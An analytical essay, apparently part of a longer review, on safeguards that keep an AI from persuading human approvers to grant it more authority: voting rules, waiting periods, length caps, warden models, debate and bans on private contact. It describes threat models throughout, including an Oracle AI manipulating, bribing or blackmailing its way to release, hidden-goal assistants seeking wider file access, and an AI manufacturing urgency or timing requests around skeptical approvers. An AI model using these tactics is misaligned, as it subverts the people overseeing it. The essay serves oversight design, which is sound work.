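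This doesn't contradict the theory of private messages, because GPT-5 had no goal that private messages could serve. The facilitated groups also had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right person, so some of the improvement may come from members being more ready to agree. That readiness would be a weakness if the AI were seeking their consent.

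An earlier experiment had less encouraging results for facilitation. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Members shared more information with GPT-4o as facilitator, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the groups' decisions. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a committee of officials.

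The closest thing to hostile persuasion before a vote is the party game Werewolf, in which hidden players try to get the others to vote out innocent people. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), a human played the game with language models. The innocent side won seven of the ten games in which the human was on it. That is a very small sample, and most of the voters were language models.

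AI systems can also become a majority in the deliberation if each approver brings an assistant. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another in changing pairs over 40 rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed about 61 percent of the final vocabulary. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but adopted it as it became usual in the group. The choice of description had no practical consequences, and no agent was trying to win an argument. The agents had influence partly because they started out more alike than the people did, as assistants based on the same model also would.

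### Writing a judgment before reading the AI's case

One rule requires each approver to write down her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this because people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own. Auditors can also compare the written views with the final vote.

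Requiring approvers to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent them from moving toward the AI afterward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates participants made independently from tissue samples with those they gave after seeing an AI's estimate. On average they moved about half the distance to the AI's figure, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already recorded a forecast moved 65 percent of the way toward advice from a company's AI and 55 percent toward advice from a personal one. When they saw both, they gave their own forecast only about a third of the weight.

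Suppose a director rates her support for a request at 40 out of 100, the AI argues for 100, and she will consent at 75 or above. If she moves halfway toward the AI's position, she reaches 70 and refuses. If she moves 65 percent of the way, she reaches 79 and consents. Writing down a first view therefore helps most when that view is far from consent, and a second AI that gives the same advice may undo the benefit.

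*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) seems to point the other way, since its participants gave an AI's recommendations too little weight compared with their own first opinions. Both findings can be true, because whether someone relies on advice too much depends on how good the advice is. Moving halfway toward the advice may be too little if the AI is accurate, but even a small move may be too much if the AI is arguing for its own promotion.

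A first judgment is more useful if it also sets a standard. Before reading the hospital AI's case, the pharmacist could write that she will consent only if no ward has more errors than it had under her own staff. The AI then can't choose a standard to suit its results. If its records leave out the one ward where it did badly, her standard gives her a reason to ask for that ward's figures.

The form should also let her say that she can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice had this effect even when it was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy. Higher stakes made people more willing to suspend judgment, which is encouraging for serious decisions. An organization could count "I can't tell" as a refusal, so uncertain approvers wouldn't have to argue for one.

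### Voting before discussion

When approvers vote separately before any discussion, the first to speak can't influence the others' initial votes. Separate votes also stop an AI from citing one approver's consent to the next, provided that it doesn't learn how anyone voted. But a first vote protects the group only if the rules specify how a refusal is handled afterward.

Making refusals final would keep the chance of a bad approval in the earlier example at 27 percent instead of 67 percent, but it would also block more good requests. If each approver accepts a good request 90 percent of the time, the request passes 73 percent of the time when refusals are final, and about 95 percent of the time when two approvers can win over the third as before.

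One compromise is to let approvers change a consent to a refusal freely during discussion, but change a refusal to a consent only if they have new evidence that the AI didn't supply. The directors could still compare their messages, and a director who had misread a request could correct herself, but the group could no longer wear down a director who had refused by repeating the AI's case. No experiment has tested this rule. It should work best when outside evidence is easy to get, such as an error log that the pharmacist can open herself, and poorly when the AI is the only source.

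### Opponents, reasons and separate questions

An organization can also assign someone to argue against every request. In the hiring experiment, most members of the facilitated groups saw at least one message arguing for an alternative, but they also saw summaries and prompts, so Córdova and colleagues can't say how much the opposing messages contributed. Asch's mistaken dissenter suggests that even a wrong objection can free others to speak. But colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object. The opponent also needs her own sources, because if she asks the AI for arguments against its request, she may get the weakest ones, as the politician did in the forum scenario.

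Shared errors are easier to find when approvers record their reasons. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. If all three directors give reasons that come from one paragraph of the AI's briefing, their approvals rest on one piece of evidence. Approvers have to write the reasons themselves, since an AI that drafted them could easily make them look varied. They also need enough time to write them, since a director with 40 forms a day would soon copy answers from one form to the next.

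Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to test whether an overseer catches them. With several approvers, this could also measure the correlation that no experiment has yet measured. A hospital might occasionally submit a request it knows is bad, written as persuasively as possible, and record who consents before the approvers discuss it. As with the quiz questions, planted requests that fooled either everyone or no one would point to a high correlation. The test would need many requests to be reliable, and approvers who knew about it might be more careful than usual.

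Giving approvers different questions directly weakens the cascade. In the example from Caillaud and Tirole, the pharmacist's signature raised the finance director's estimate because a project that was good for one was usually good for the other. If their questions were unrelated, her estimate would stay at 35 percent and she would refuse without reading the report. This would block good projects as well as bad ones, unless the organization required her to read it whatever she expected.

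Giving approvers separate questions also limits the persuader in Bardhi and Guo's model, but it has a further drawback when approvers must combine what they know. The hiring groups failed because the facts were divided among their members. A hospital that gives the error log to one director and the staffing figures to another may never notice that the errors happen on the understaffed wards. Each director can check a separate question, but at least one of them should have all the records and the time to read them together.

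## Waiting periods before consent takes effect

Even with rules for discussion, approvers still decide while the AI's case is fresh in their minds. A waiting period gives them time for second thoughts by setting a fixed delay between the request and the AI receiving its new authority. Many laws require similar delays for personal decisions. Grossmann's *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) lists mandatory waits for buying a gun, abortion, sterilization, marriage, divorce and adoption, and notes that all of them separate the choice from the act.

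### Three places for the delay

A delay before the decision prevents approvers from voting until some time after they receive the request. For example, if the hospital's AI asks on Monday for permission to release prescriptions unsupervised, the three directors cannot vote before Friday. By then, any alarm, enthusiasm or gratitude the AI stirred up should have faded.

With a waiting period, the directors can vote immediately, but the AI's new authority starts a week later. During that week, a director can withdraw her consent, and people who had no vote, such as ward nurses or the security team, can object.

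Some waiting periods end with a second vote, which the proposal must also pass. Sweden's parliament, for example, can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. The interval gives people time to find contrary evidence, and the second vote requires the approvers to consider it. The election may also replace members who were persuaded by a bad argument in the first vote.

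Grossmann asked a representative sample of U.S. adults to set rules for someone playing a risky game, in which the player opened boxes worth $20 each and lost everything if one of them held the "curveball". The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and some could also impose a day's wait. Those who could impose a wait set caps just as tight as the others did, and they expected the wait to improve the player's choice only slightly. Grossmann suggests that waiting affects moderate people while a cap restrains extreme ones. By the same logic, a hospital that adds a waiting period would keep its limits on what the AI may do rather than relax them in exchange.

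### How long AI persuasion lasts

A delay meant to let approvers cool down works only if the AI's influence fades while they wait, and the best-known measurement suggests that it may not. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, present evidence against a conspiracy theory in conversations with people who believed it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent. The researchers reported that the effect remained two months later, but they checked this only for the first of their two experiments.

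*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 and say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though the article doesn't say whether they repeated the two-month follow-up.

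The effects of persuasion on policy opinions fade faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up, from September 2026. Among the 2,782 participants who rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving about 14 percent. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

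The two results suggest that most of the loss comes early. If an effect kept shrinking to about 40 percent of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but a seventh of the effect remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and policies.

Shifts in moral judgment may fade less in the short run. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral they found certain behavior. Their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after a chatbot pushed them toward stricter judgments, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Only a few dozen people took part in this comparison, so the further rise may be chance, but there was no sign that the shift was fading.

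These figures suggest that short waiting periods would do little. If all three hospital directors start at 65 on the scale of support, need 75 to consent, and gain 25 points from hearing the AI's case, they would still be between 74 and 75.5 after a month, assuming the gain fades at the rate measured for GPT-4o. That is close to the threshold. A wait of three days would probably change very little, though none of these studies measured the first few days. After ten months the directors would be below 70 and would refuse, but few organizations could wait that long for every request.

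The effects of good arguments also fade, along with those of bad ones. No experiment here has tested whether false claims, which persuade people about as well as true ones, lose their effect sooner. In the September follow-up, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, although some theories of persuasion imply that AI's effects should fade especially fast because its long, rapid messages leave listeners less time to think of objections. So a long wait makes approvers harder to persuade of anything, and there is no evidence that it weakens manipulation more than sound argument.

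Consent is also an act, and people's acts may not follow their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed what people did, such as signing a petition. Supplying information worked well for changing attitudes but poorly for changing behavior. An approver might therefore sign a request she only half believes in, or decline to sign one she still believes in. The follow-up on donations to Save the Children comes closer to a second vote after a delay. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI about the charity gave no measurably larger share of it than those who had talked about something else.

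### Time to think before choosing

A delay can help even if the persuasion doesn't fade, because approvers can use it to think. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) tested this with online workers who had to divide tedious tasks between two one-hour periods. Putting tasks off usually meant more work in total. Some workers chose as soon as they had read the instructions, while others had to wait an hour after reading them. Workers put every task in the first period in 46 percent of choices without the wait and 73 percent with it.

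Another group also waited an hour but learned about the choice only afterward, and they decided much like the people who hadn't waited. The benefit therefore came from having the choice in mind during the wait. A hospital that wants this benefit should start the waiting period when the directors have the full request and its evidence, because a week that starts with a one-line notice gives them little to think about.

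In a laboratory version, Imas and colleagues also gave participants unannounced trick questions that reward careful thinking. People who had waited did no better on them. Waiting evidently made them think harder only about the choice they knew was coming. If an AI changes its request on the last day of the wait, the directors have had no time to think about the new version, so the waiting period should restart.

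The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. A grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, gave customers a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. A quarter of the customers who could use the coupon at once redeemed it on the first day they could, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day before using it.

Nobody in these experiments tried to talk participants into the worse choice during the wait, and the information participants thought about was true. An approver who spends a week thinking over a misleading briefing may only become more confident in it. The participants' main weakness was impatience, which may matter to a director who wants her evenings free but probably explains few bad decisions by officials.

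### A right to withdraw and a compulsory pause

A compulsory pause applies even to people who have no doubts, unlike a right to withdraw, which people must choose to use. The right to withdraw has a long record in U.S. consumer law, which has for decades given buyers three days to cancel certain contracts. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* says such rules aim to protect buyers from sellers with superior skill and knowledge. Approvers face a similar problem with a persuasive AI.

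Buyers rarely use their right to cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to the rules, which reported few cancellations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014), only five of the businesses lost more than 10 percent of their customers to cancellations. Businesses that explained the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations, but these remained rare. Sovern said one problem is that buyers often don't realize they want to cancel until after the deadline.

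A right to cancel may be valuable even if few people use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may make better offers because they know buyers can cancel. An AI might likewise make a more honest request if the approvers could easily withdraw their consent. However, Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent of them responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to go ahead.

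Asking approvers to confirm their consent may therefore protect them much more than permitting them to withdraw it. Say each of three directors has a 40 percent chance of developing doubts about a bad request during the wait, and only one doubter in ten would take the trouble to withdraw. The chance that at least one director stops the request is

$$1 - 0.96^3 \approx 0.12$$

If the request lapses unless all three confirm it, and doubters don't confirm, the chance is

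$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$$

The confirmation rule would also stop more sound requests. If each director had a 10 percent chance of doubting a sound request, the rule would stop about 27 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent under the right to withdraw.

### The Drift Protocol theft

Drift Protocol, an exchange for trading cryptocurrency futures, let any two members of its five-member Security Council approve changes to its most important settings, with no delay before the changes took effect. On April 1, 2026, thieves who had won the approvals they needed from council members took about $285 million.

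The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the preparation in *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). From the fall of 2025 the group posed as a trading firm. Its members met Drift's staff in person at industry conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then induced two council members to unknowingly approve changes that handed over control of the exchange. The final stage took roughly 12 minutes, according to Collins's *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (2026). Drift later attributed the theft to a group affiliated with the North Korean state.

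A short delay before the vote would probably not have helped, because trust built over six months would not fade in three days. More time to think would not have helped much either, since Collins says the signers had no practical way to verify what they were signing. He argues that the remedy is to show signers what a transaction does in a form they can check.

A delay between approval and effect could have given people other than the approvers time to notice and stop the changes. Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours, so that security teams can review a major change and halt it. Three council members had not approved the changes, and a pending transfer of control is easier to notice over two days than over 12 minutes, though nobody can know whether they would have noticed it.

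Such a delay can bring a k-of-n rule closer to unanimity. In the earlier example of five approvers who differ in how easily the AI persuades them, a two-of-five rule let it approach only the two easiest, who both consented 63 percent of the time. If any of the other three can cancel the decision during the wait, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing the problem and doing so, the AI succeeds only

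$$0.63 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.22$$

of the time. The organization still needs only two consents for an ordinary request, so one approver on holiday doesn't block it.

It is unclear how long Drift had been without a delay. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency crime, says that Drift moved to a new two-of-five council on March 27, five days before the theft, and that this removed the delay. Crowell & Moring says only that the exchange carried out changes instantly. The part of Drift's account that Collins quotes attributes the theft to compromised approvals, probably obtained through deception, and doesn't mention the delay.

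If TRM Labs is right, the organization gave up its last safeguard through an ordinary administrative change. An AI with a good record could ask for the same change, plausibly arguing that two weeks is too long to wait for a system that has made no mistakes. A rule that shortens the delay should therefore take effect only after the full existing delay.

In this case, one patient adversary won the trust of a whole organization and then needed approvals from only two of its five signers. The thieves were people, and they deceived the signers about what the approvals did, so the case is not evidence of how well an AI could argue.

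### Evidence that arrives during the wait

The value of a waiting period depends on how quickly contrary evidence can surface. Suppose a request for approval at a hospital relies on records that omit the one ward where the AI did badly, and each day there is a 5 percent chance that someone finds the missing figures. The chance that someone finds them is about 14 percent within three days, 51 percent within two weeks and 79 percent within a month. If the hospital publishes its ward figures only every quarter, a two-week wait might achieve nothing, but a wait that always lasted until the next quarterly report could expose the omission.

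Waiting longer cannot give the approvers some kinds of evidence. If an AI behaves well only because it lacks the authority it is asking for, another month without incident will improve its record without showing how it would behave once it had that authority.

Earlier persuasion may also affect how approvers interpret new information that arrives during the waiting period. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments conducted after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The results suggest that one conversation with a chatbot may make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. That would be a good effect, but an AI seeking authority could similarly prepare the directors to dismiss the ward's bad figures when they appear.

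A second vote is most useful when it brings in new people or new sources. In the earlier illustration, three independent approvers all consent to a bad request 27 percent of the time. If three other independent approvers must also consent, the chance falls to about 7.5 percent. If the original three vote again and have learned nothing in between, it stays at 27 percent. If six different people rely on the same misleading record, which persuades everyone 60 percent of the time, the second vote lowers the chance of unanimous consent by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

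### When waiting helps the persuader

As far as the published accounts show, participants in the follow-up studies heard nothing more from the researchers' AI after their conversations. A hospital director, however, would keep talking to her AI every day. If the AI is allowed to keep making its case during the waiting period, the wait gives it more time to persuade her.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let each conversation add 13 points to a director's support, and let 40 percent of the accumulated shift survive to the next month. A director who has one conversation and then a month without contact votes with a shift of about 5 points. If she has another conversation just before the vote, the shift is about 18. With monthly conversations it levels off at

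$$\frac{13}{1 - 0.4} \approx 22$$

points. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which may be too generous to the AI. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's influence declined as people got used to it. The researchers behind the September follow-up name repeated conversations as an open question. *Talk2AI* (2026) has assembled data that could help to answer it, from 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves.

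A waiting period can also help an AI that wants consent. The AI can learn which objections the directors have raised and prepare answers, wait for the most skeptical director to go on leave, or give her staff briefings that support its case. A director who has voted yes may also defend her vote to colleagues during the wait and grow more attached to it. Organizations can remove some of these advantages by barring the AI from discussing the request until the wait ends, but they still have to decide which channels the ban covers.

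### Requests that cannot wait

Every delay holds up sound requests as well as bad ones, and Grossmann notes that it burdens people who had already thought the matter through. Let a tenth of all requests be bad, let H be the harm that a bad grant does, and let B be the benefit of a sound one for each day it is in force. With the 5 percent daily chance of discovery used above, a two-week wait is worthwhile if

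$$0.1 \times 0.51 \times H > 0.9 \times 14 \times B$$

This holds when H is more than about 250 times B, which means a bad grant of permission must do at least as much harm as a sound one does good in roughly eight months. That seems plausible for permission to release prescriptions unsupervised, but not for permission to reorder stationery, where a hospital would waste two weeks by waiting.

Waiting periods are harder to apply in emergencies. If half the pharmacists fall ill during a flu outbreak, a two-week wait could hurt patients who need their medicine today. Approvers could be allowed to skip the wait for urgent requests, but an AI that wants to avoid scrutiny will then claim urgency. Suppose that, of 100 requests, ten are bad and nine of the sound ones are truly urgent. If the AI marks every bad request urgent, ten of the 19 requests on the fast route will be bad.

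The AI may also be able to create real urgency. A system that schedules the pharmacists' work could let a backlog build up until the directors have to choose between unsupervised release and patients going without medicine. It could also hold back a request until the busiest week of the year. In the advertising experiments described earlier, claims that only a few items were left put shoppers off, so a clumsy claim of urgency may alert the directors, though a real backlog probably won't.

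Organizations can make emergency exemptions from the waiting period less attractive to the AI. Someone with information from outside the system should confirm that the emergency exists. The directors should consider whether people could handle it instead, for example by calling in pharmacists from another hospital. If they do grant the AI authority without the wait, that authority should cover only the emergency and expire automatically within a few days. To keep it, the AI would have to go through the ordinary waiting period, and the directors would decide after the backlog had cleared.

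## Limits on how the AI may reach the approvers

A hospital that forbids its AI to discuss a request during the waiting period still has to decide what counts as discussing it. The AI may also write the weekly error report, answer a director's question about drug stocks and draft a memo for her deputy, and it can argue for the request in any of these. Organizations can restrict how much the AI says, to whom and in what form. They can also give the approvers other advisers whose advice they can compare with the AI's.

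### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed the strictest version of this idea, an Oracle AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, and they found faults in various methods of controlling it.

The Oracle's answers can still be dangerous. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a follow-up to that analysis, lists ways an Oracle might get itself released, including social manipulation, pretending to be benevolent, bribery, blackmail, and answers that subtly change the world. For its worst case, it assumes that the Oracle's overriding goal is to escape and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead to its release. The paper proposes two designs. In the first, the Oracle chooses its answer as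 if nobody would read it, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating a reader. In the second, an answer can carry only a small amount of information, such as a choice from a short list.

An approver can use the second design for part of her job. If the chief pharmacist asks which of 12 wards had the most prescribing errors, the AI can only name a ward. It might name the wrong one, but it can't argue that the errors don't matter. For the rest of her job she needs reasons, which the AI can't give under this design, so most organizations would have to choose looser limits.

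| Limit | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on length and speed | More claims than an approver has time to check | A few well-chosen claims, true or false |
| Text only | Voice, face and pressure to answer at once | Written argument |
| One identical submission to all | Private versions and back-and-forth | A case good enough to persuade everyone |
| No private contact | Side conversations with one approver | Influence through staff and reports |
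| No memory of individual approvers | Records of what has worked on each person | The approver's own trust in the AI |
| No assistants built on the same model | Advisers that may share the AI's errors or aims | Other assistants that read the same records |

### Human speed and human length

The cap on length and speed has the best evidence because researchers have tested it directly. In the second experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they limited some of the AI models to roughly a human debater's message length and pace. Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. The researchers aimed for 51 words and 92 seconds with the capped AI.

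Telling the models to be brief didn't work well. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers reset the target every day until the overall average length came close to the debaters'. An organization that wants a firm cap would need software that rejects longer messages.

The capped AI and the coached debaters each moved people by about 9.7 points, and the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. Without the cap, the AI was 4.2 points more persuasive. The cap reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the capped AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than they did for the uncapped AI. Their ratings of how well it understood them, and how much they enjoyed the conversation, fell by about half as much.

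The cap limited the length of each message but not the total. Participants exchanged an average of 6.4 turns with the capped AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Multiplying turns by average message length gives about 350 words for the AI and 280 for the debaters. The AI made 12 claims, and the debaters made fewer than five. A hospital would do better to cap the whole request, including answers to follow-up questions.

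Being only as persuasive as the experts doesn't make the AI safe, because the experts shifted strangers by nearly ten points in a single text conversation. Letting such an AI lobby approvers would be like a hospital letting champion debaters lobby its directors for permission to release drugs unchecked.

In the earlier example, an AI that moved three directors by 13 points each won over two of them. A capped AI that moves them by 9.7 points wins over only one, because the second reaches 74.7 and needs 75 to approve. The cap therefore narrowly stops the request under a two-of-three rule, and it would have failed if the second director had started one point higher. It also doesn't address repeated requests.

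A cap on claims may also miss what makes people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that information that changes people's attitudes may do little to change their behavior. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI well above the canvassers for getting them to plan how they would give and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. An AI can do both in 50 words. But participants rated the AI higher on everything, so those ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

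### Text, a single submission and no memory

A text-only rule probably makes the AI only a little less persuasive. The paper on the debater experiments cites recent studies which found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, and that adding attentive listening to video conversations made no difference. Nobody has repeated the debater experiments with an AI that speaks. The better reason for the rule is that text leaves a complete record, which the other approvers and an auditor can read later.

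Requiring one written submission for all approvers prevents the AI from conversing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message, so replacing conversation with a fixed message would remove 29 to 34 percent of the effect, about the same as the cap on length and speed. Using both limits probably wouldn't double the reduction, since a short fixed message already limits the number of claims. A single submission also stops the AI from telling each approver something different, which is most useful under a k-of-n rule.

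The evidence for deleting the AI's records of individual approvers is weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting. In one 2024 study, messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while the large experiments with British adults found only small gains. A year of working with a director might teach an AI more than any profile, and deleting what it learned takes little effort. But if the AI has been right about prescriptions for a year, the director will remember that and still trust it.

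### A second AI that warns the approver

Another approach lets the AI talk freely and gives the approver an adviser of her own. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people recruited online. Each participant chatted with an AI while deciding which of two candidates to hire, which folders to open to a coding assistant, whether to pitch a bold or a safe plan to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of these four decisions, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and in the other two it gave honest help.

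Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation. After each message from the first AI, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. It couldn't block or change a message, and the first AI never saw the notes.

Participants made the decision the hidden-goal AI wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the coding assistant and 38 for the board pitch. For the hiring decision it was 19 points, which could be due to chance. Giving the hidden-goal AI the participant's personality scores and answers to a short knowledge test made no measurable difference.

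The coding assistant comes closest to an AI asking for authority. While building a simple website, an assistant with a hidden goal used a series of small yes-or-no requests to try to gain access to the user's whole home directory. In one note, the warden told a participant that this access would expose all of their personal files and wasn't needed for a website project.

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often than those without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Participants working with an honest coding assistant were less willing to open a folder it needed when they had a warden, but they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. For a request about an AI's authority, granting less than requested could be better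 than approving or refusing it outright.

The warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched, which matters because approvers may never have an adviser as capable as the AI seeking their approval. Wachowiak and colleagues also tested wardens of different capability in simulations where AI models played the users. The hidden-goal AI succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 percent with a warden as capable as the hidden-goal AI. Full explanations worked much better than a bare warning. The simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how people would respond.

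### Three approvers with wardens

If a bad request needs the consent of three approvers, and each is as easy to persuade as a participant in the experiment, the chances without and with wardens are

$$0.654^3 \approx 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.304^3 \approx 0.03$$

The warden cuts the risk by about half with one approver and by about nine tenths with three. Those figures assume that errors are unrelated across approvers and across wardens. But a hospital would more likely buy one warden and give a copy to each director, and the copies would tend to miss the same things.

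Suppose the shared warden either exposes a bad request to all three directors, who then refuse, or misses it for all three, who then respond as if they had no warden. To match the 30.4 percent in the experiment, it would have to miss about 46 percent of bad requests, since 0.46 × 0.654 is about 0.30. All three directors would then consent to

$$0.46 \times 0.28 \approx 0.13$$

of the bad requests. That is less than half the rate without a warden but more than four times the rate with independent wardens.

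The 3 percent figure may also be optimistic for reasons unrelated to independence. The prompt that Wachowiak and colleagues gave the hidden-goal AI didn't mention a warden, and a more capable AI that expected one could write messages to satisfy both readers. The participants could also check what the AI told them against candidates' profiles and funds' figures that came directly from the researchers, which a director who gets her figures from the AI can't do.

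### Two AIs that argue against each other

An organization can also give the opposing case as much space as the request. In AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and the participants chose again. In another group, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the participants' questions.

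Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with the single adviser, a change that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy also rose after a debate, from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and fell after a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. An approver who hears only the AI's case is in the same position as the people with a single adviser.

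In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw a debate improved, but their final accuracy was less than eight percentage points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had also started lower than the single-adviser group, which gave them more room to improve.

Combining judges' separate answers by majority vote worked somewhat better, with groups going from 43.1 to 62.5 percent correct. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 to 63 percent. This supports letting approvers vote before they confer.

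Debate would be harder to arrange for a request about the AI itself. The experiment's questions had known answers, and the debaters had no obvious interest in them. If two copies of the hospital's AI debated whether it should release prescriptions alone, the copy assigned to object might want the request to succeed and could slightly weaken its objections. Using another developer's model as the opponent would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models trained on similar data may share errors, and the opponent would still need records that the first AI hadn't written.

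### The approvers' own assistants

Directors may already use AI assistants to summarize long requests. If an assistant runs on the same model as the AI making the request, that model is in effect summarizing its own request. In the warden experiment, the warden helped even though both models came from Google's Gemini family. But the researchers had put the hidden goal only in the first model's instructions. If an AI had picked up a hidden goal in training, an assistant built on the same model might have it as well.

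In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, people tended to follow a second AI when it was persuaded, but they shifted less when it resisted than when there was no second AI. An assistant that reliably resists weak arguments would therefore protect an approver, while one that the AI persuades could leave her worse off than if she had read the request alone.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge debates in panels, which gives some idea of what happens when assistants confer. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. In panels of seven drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Judges who had the right answer but were in the minority gave it up more often in the uniform panels than in the mixed ones. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models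 may not explain the whole difference.

The three directors' assistants should therefore differ from one another and from the AI making the request. A hospital with one software contract may find that difficult. The assistants would also have to allow for uncertainty, because AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know.

### The legal ban on private contact

Legal systems have long restricted private persuasion of decision-makers. Lawyers call one side's private contact with a judge or official an ex parte communication. Judges' codes of conduct generally forbid it, except on matters such as scheduling that don't concern the merits.

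Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (Office of the Federal Register) is the rule for U.S. agencies that decide a matter after a formal hearing. Congress enacted it as part of the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, according to *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (FindLaw).

Under this section, an interested person outside the agency may not privately communicate about the merits of a decision with anyone involved in making it, and those officials may not start such a communication either. The ban covers agency members, administrative law judges and any employee reasonably expected to take part in the decision. Anyone who receives a forbidden message must put it on the public record, or, if the contact was oral, a memo of what each side said. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require that party to show why its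 claim shouldn't be dismissed.

A hospital could copy most of this. The AI would submit its case to a file that all three directors can read, and a director who received anything else about the request would add it to the file along with her reply. All three would then have evidence of a private approach to one of them, and the hospital could reject the request because of it. The rule also helps when manipulation looks like ordinary good advice, because directors can report any private message about the request without having to judge whether it is manipulative.

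The exceptions would cause more trouble. Section 557(d) applies only to communications relevant to the merits, allows private contact where other law authorizes it, and doesn't entitle agencies to withhold information from Congress. It is fairly clear when a human lobbyist is discussing the merits. But when an AI talks to the pharmacist every day, each good piece of advice is also a reason to trust it with more. Banning all such advice would stop the AI from doing its job, while banning only explicit discussion of the request would still allow the most persuasive communication.

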